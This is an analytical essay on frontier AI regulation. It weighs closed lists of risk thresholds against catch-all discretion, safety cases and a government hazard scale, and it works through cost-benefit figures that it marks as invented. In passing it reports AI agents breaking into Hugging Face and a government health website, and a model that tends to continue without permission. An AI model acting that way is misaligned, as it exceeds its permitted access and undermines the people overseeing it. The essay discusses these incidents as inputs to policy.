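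The argument therefore requires only that a particular list omit a grave danger or that its thresholds measure one badly. The danger doesn't have to be one that nobody imagined. This weaker premise is much easier to defend, since Anthropic had no threshold for hacking when it withheld Mythos Preview, although OpenAI had one.

### How broad a category can be

A closed list can cover almost every risk if its categories are broad enough. Under a framework text from METR (2025), a risk is systemic if it involves foreseeable, large-scale harm to people's health, safety or rights, to security, or to society in general. It is hard to think of a disaster this definition would exclude.

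But somebody has to decide what is foreseeable and how much harm is "large-scale", so a category this broad works much like an open-ended clause. A list of three broad categories could leave more to judgement than a list of ten narrow ones with a catch-all for similar cases, so how much judgement a rule's wording requires matters more than whether it formally has a catch-all.

Some categories are broad but still limited to one subject. "Loss of control" could cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face and GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to continue without permission. It would not cover a model that obediently helped its owner manipulate millions of people. A list of broad categories would therefore miss fewer unnamed dangers, but it could still miss some.

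A broad definition in one part of a law also doesn't help if a duty depends on a narrower one elsewhere. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's duty to report serious incidents depends on a single definition of uncertain scope. LawAI thinks this uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. It recommends interpreting the duty according to its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

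Other laws can cover some of what a list omits. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Such liability applies to any danger, listed or not. However, courts award damages only after the harm, and a company might be unable to pay for a very large disaster. Amodei doesn't think liability is enough without regulation.

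### How fast a list can change

Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, so a list can be updated quickly. But none of the five had a threshold for hacking, not even those issued after Mythos Preview. Faster revision would not have added one, because the obstacle was Anthropic's view of what belonged on the list.

Governments are slower to update. National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a Chinese classification of AI risks and countermeasures, followed editions in 2024 and 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would update its evaluations every quarter, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. Australia plans to require companies to respond to new standards as technology changes, which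 would let officials revise the details without a new law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet specified any thresholds.

Even a quarterly review can be too slow. If new dangers appear at random through the year, the average wait is six months for a yearly review and six weeks for a quarterly one, plus the time to draft the change. GPT-6 Astra went from OpenAI's first warning to release in 27 days, so if the list hadn't covered the danger it posed, a quarterly review would probably have come too late.

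The danger can also arise before release. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially as risks now emerge during development.

Updating faster has a drawback too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing California's SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who respond too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that can inform later rules.

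Another solution is to slow the technology down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that developers should slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Slower progress would give regulators more time to revise a list, but the law would also have to define what triggers the speed limit.

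The premise about updating therefore holds for most statutes but not for company policies. An agency with the power to change a list would fall somewhere in between, though the European Commission's delay over its compute threshold is not encouraging.

### Whether anyone would act

A person can act on an unlisted danger only if they know about it and are willing to stop a release. Developers know the most about their models but profit from releasing them. Officials have less reason to want a release, but they often know only what developers tell them.

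Nat Purser, whose group supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do. The Australian government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate after the company's agents got into a government health website. An open-ended power would have been little use to officials who didn't know about the agents.

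The American agency that tests frontier models is also weak. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a centre with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and former officials said the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Some hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, but critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings the industry dislikes.

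The opposite view also has some support, because people with discretion do sometimes stop things. The Commerce Department acted within a day in June, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra although no listed threshold clearly required it. In November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed some training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). There is much less evidence that people with discretion stop the right things, because nobody can observe what a withheld model would have done.

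California may try to provide both the power to act and the information needed to use it. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that recommendations Governor Newsom released on 18 November would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, without which the shutdown power would be much less useful.

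### What a catch-all would save and cost

A catch-all is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 per cent of planned releases are dangerous and that a closed list misses 30 per cent of the dangerous ones. In 1,000 planned releases, 20 are dangerous, and the list stops 14 of them. If a catch-all stops three of the other six, and each of those three would have caused $100 billion in harm, it prevents $300 billion in harm, or $300 million per planned release.

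The other 980 releases are harmless. If officials wrongly halt 5 per cent of them, the 49 halts cost $98 billion at $2 billion each, or an average of $98 million across all 1,000 releases. After subtracting this cost, the catch-all is worth about $202 million per release.

If a dangerous release would cause only $20 billion in harm, the catch-all saves $60 million per release and still costs $98 million, so it no longer pays. The break-even point is about $33 billion. Other inputs matter just as much:

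| Assumption changed | Saved per release | Cost per release |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $98 million |
| A dangerous release causes $20 billion in harm | $60 million | $98 million |
| The list misses 10 per cent of dangerous releases | $100 million | $98 million |
| Officials can't tell which models are dangerous, and halt 5 per cent of both kinds | $30 million | $98 million |
| Officials wrongly halt 2 per cent of harmless releases | $300 million | $39 million |
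| A wrongful halt costs $400 million | $300 million | $20 million |

A better list makes a catch-all less valuable, and at a miss rate of 10 per cent the catch-all's benefits and drawbacks are almost equal. Officials who can't recognise danger would do all the damage of wrongful halts and prevent very little harm, so giving more discretion to an agency that lacks information could easily make things worse.

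Even on the original figures, officials would be wrong in 49 of their 52 halts. The catch-all would still be well worth having, but the three correct halts would be hard to distinguish from the mistaken ones because no disaster would follow any of them. An agency with that record might not keep its power to halt releases for long.

Developers can estimate what a halt would cost them in sales, but not what it would cost their customers. Nobody knows how many releases are dangerous, how many of those a list misses, how well officials would recognise them, how often officials would halt a harmless model, or how much harm a dangerous one would do. Recently disclosed incidents have stayed below $1 billion in damage, as Baker Botts noted. But in September Amodei warned that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months, as The Indian Express reported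 in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. People who accept his warning will probably want the catch-all, while those who expect future harm to resemble past incidents will reject it.

Experience won't settle this question soon. On the original figures, a dangerous model gets past the list in 0.6 per cent of releases. At that rate, the chance of seeing no such failure in 100 releases is still 55 per cent. It would take about 500 releases without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 0.6 per cent, and by then the models would have changed a great deal.

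The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a halt may only postpone the harm, if a competitor releases a similar model a few months later. That would make the catch-all less valuable. On the other hand, the calculation treats a $100 billion disaster as 50 times as bad as a $2 billion delay. People who think society might not recover from the worst disasters will give them more weight.

### Limiting discretion

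A good limit on officials' discretion makes wrongful halts rarer or cheaper without preventing justified ones.

Time limits make halts cheaper. Suppose a 100-day halt causes a $2 billion loss, and the loss is proportional to the halt's length. A 20-day limit reduces the loss to $400 million, and the catch-all clause is then worth having if a dangerous release would cause more than about $6.5 billion in harm. But if officials can't finish investigating in 20 days, they may have to allow the release of a dangerous model. Letting them renew the halt only if they have new evidence is a reasonable compromise.

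A deadline for the government's review works differently, because missing it can allow the model to be released. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to evaluate a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. This protects developers from endless delay, but a dangerous model could be released because an overworked reviewer was slow. The bill would be safer if the clock stopped while the NSA waited for information it needed from the developer.

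Requiring officials to state their reasons takes little effort and makes unequal treatment easier to notice. Anthropic suggested in its June framework that an agency should hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards. Nobody outside the agency could check this without knowing the standards and how officials had applied them. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House has talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for judging cyber risks but doesn't plan to publish the details. The column partly defends the secrecy because an early look at new models could help the government with cyber offence and defence. That is a good reason to keep particular software flaws secret, but a weaker reason to hide the criteria.

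Court approval should prevent some halts that officials order for political reasons. It is less likely to correct an honest technical mistake, because a judge will usually have to choose between the agency's experts and the developer's. The AEGIS draft would require a judge's approval before a halt, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows review afterwards. Requiring approval first is reasonable for a model that the developer can withdraw later. It is much riskier when the developer is about to publish the weights, and a short halt followed by a quick hearing seems better then.

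Outside evaluators could reduce wrongful halts by giving officials better information. Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", in which developers choose the least demanding evaluators. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign highly rated ones to developers at random. But there may not be enough good evaluators to assign, and Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar gap in an OpenAI proposal, which specifies how federal law would override state law much more fully than it specifies thresholds, measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. thezvi doubts that audits will have much force and thinks any developer that wanted to game a required risk report probably could.

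One of Anthropic's suggested limits would remove the catch-all. Under "cabined discretion", an agency could act only on specific violations, not on its own assessment of risk. A finding that a model was dangerous would count only if the danger was in a listed category. This would restrain a politically motivated official very effectively, but if an evaluator found a grave danger outside the list, the agency could do nothing about it.

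Regular reviews of the list reduce the need for discretion. Anthropic recommends that an agency review which developers are covered at least once a year, and the agency could review the list of risks at the same time. Drafters could also require officials who use the catch-all to propose a new listed threshold within, say, six months, or give up the power to halt models over that danger. Developers would then be without a defined threshold only for a limited time, and the list would improve as officials used the catch-all.

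Time limits and written reasons seem the best places to start, because they take few resources and don't require anyone to predict what a model will do. Good evaluators would probably help more, but training enough of them will take years.

### Changing who has to prove what

Under a closed list, a developer can release a model unless somebody shows that it meets a listed condition. If nobody has tested for a danger, the release goes ahead. If the rule requires a safety case instead, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, and missing evidence counts against the release.

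A safety case starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model to the public will not significantly increase the risk of a catastrophe". The developer divides this claim into smaller ones that it can support with evidence. It might argue that the model isn't capable of causing serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model reliably behaves as intended. A reviewer then looks for weak evidence, missing steps and ways the whole argument could be wrong.

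If a closed list omits fraud, the developer of the model that can run tailored scams never has to discuss the subject. A reviewer of a safety case, even without a fraud threshold, can ask what would happen if criminals used the model to cheat pensioners, and can withhold approval until the developer has an answer.

Some arguments also cover dangers that neither side has thought of. If a model has no internet access, works only inside a sealed system and has a human check every output, these restrictions limit many kinds of harm at once. A developer can also argue that the model has no capabilities beyond those of a widely used older model, which works in a similar way if the comparison is thorough. Such arguments reduce the reliance on a list. They are harder to make for the most capable models, because developers want to connect these models to other systems and because the models can do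 many things their predecessors could not.

A developer can also write a safety case that covers only listed dangers. The developer then bears the burden of proof, but the safety case doesn't address dangers missing from the list. Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework comes close to this. According to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), it would keep covered models off the market until an independent audit confirmed that they met the applicable safeguards and standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write measurable standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The auditor would mostly check models against standards that already existed.

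Some companies review their own safety cases. An assessment by the Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes a developer's framework that includes a safety case review before deployment, as part of a process meant to keep the remaining risk acceptable. When a company reviews its own case, the burden of proof shifts formally but not in practice, because the people who must be convinced still want to sell the model.

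A safety case shows that, given certain assumptions and evidence, the reviewer found no sufficient reason to expect a catastrophe. It cannot show that a model has no unforeseen dangers. If the developer and the reviewer both miss a danger, the case may still look complete, and a long document full of test results may even make the reviewer too confident. The assumptions can also become false after release, when customers connect the model to new tools or use it in ways that nobody tested.

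The standard of proof involves the same trade-off as a catch-all. If reviewers demand near certainty, they will hold back many harmless models, and if they accept any plausible story, the safety case becomes a formality. "Safe enough" is itself open-ended, so limits on reviewers' discretion matter here too.

### A government scale of hazards

Another proposal would keep a list but have the US government write it instead of the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), which has no named author, calls for the government to set AI hazard levels and the safeguards that each level requires. NIST would write them with the Energy Department's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies. They would have six months to publish the levels and a plan for implementing them.

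The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents. The proposal is modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It also calls for teams of federal examiners to work inside the leading developers, with full access to facilities and models. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks or misrepresented their models' safety could face civil penalties.

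A common scale would make it easier for outsiders to compare a model that one company rates as High with another company's model. This is hard now because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different thresholds. A common scale would also prevent developers from moving a threshold shortly before a release. In this respect it resembles the standards that ARI and its allies requested from the Senate.

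The nuclear comparison is less helpful for measurement. The Energy Department categorises facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which staff can measure. There is no equally reliable way to measure whether a model can evade human control. A scale with official levels might make uncertain test results look more exact than they are.

The proposed scale is also a closed list. It has no level for mass manipulation or large-scale fraud, and the examiners would have to limit themselves to national security. They might discover an unlisted danger while watching models being built, but the proposal doesn't state whether they could stop a release because of it, or even because of a listed danger.

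Biosafety practice suggests an improvement. The CDC's guidance keeps microbes that closely resemble the most dangerous known ones at the highest containment level until there is enough data to move them down. An AI scale could likewise place any model that was substantially more capable than its predecessors at a high level by default, and let the developer justify a lower one with a safety case. Strong safeguards would then be in place even for dangers nobody had foreseen. If 98 per cent of releases are harmless, as in the invented figures, most of the models that started at the high level wouldn't need to be there, so the scheme would be practical only if reviewers could move them down quickly.
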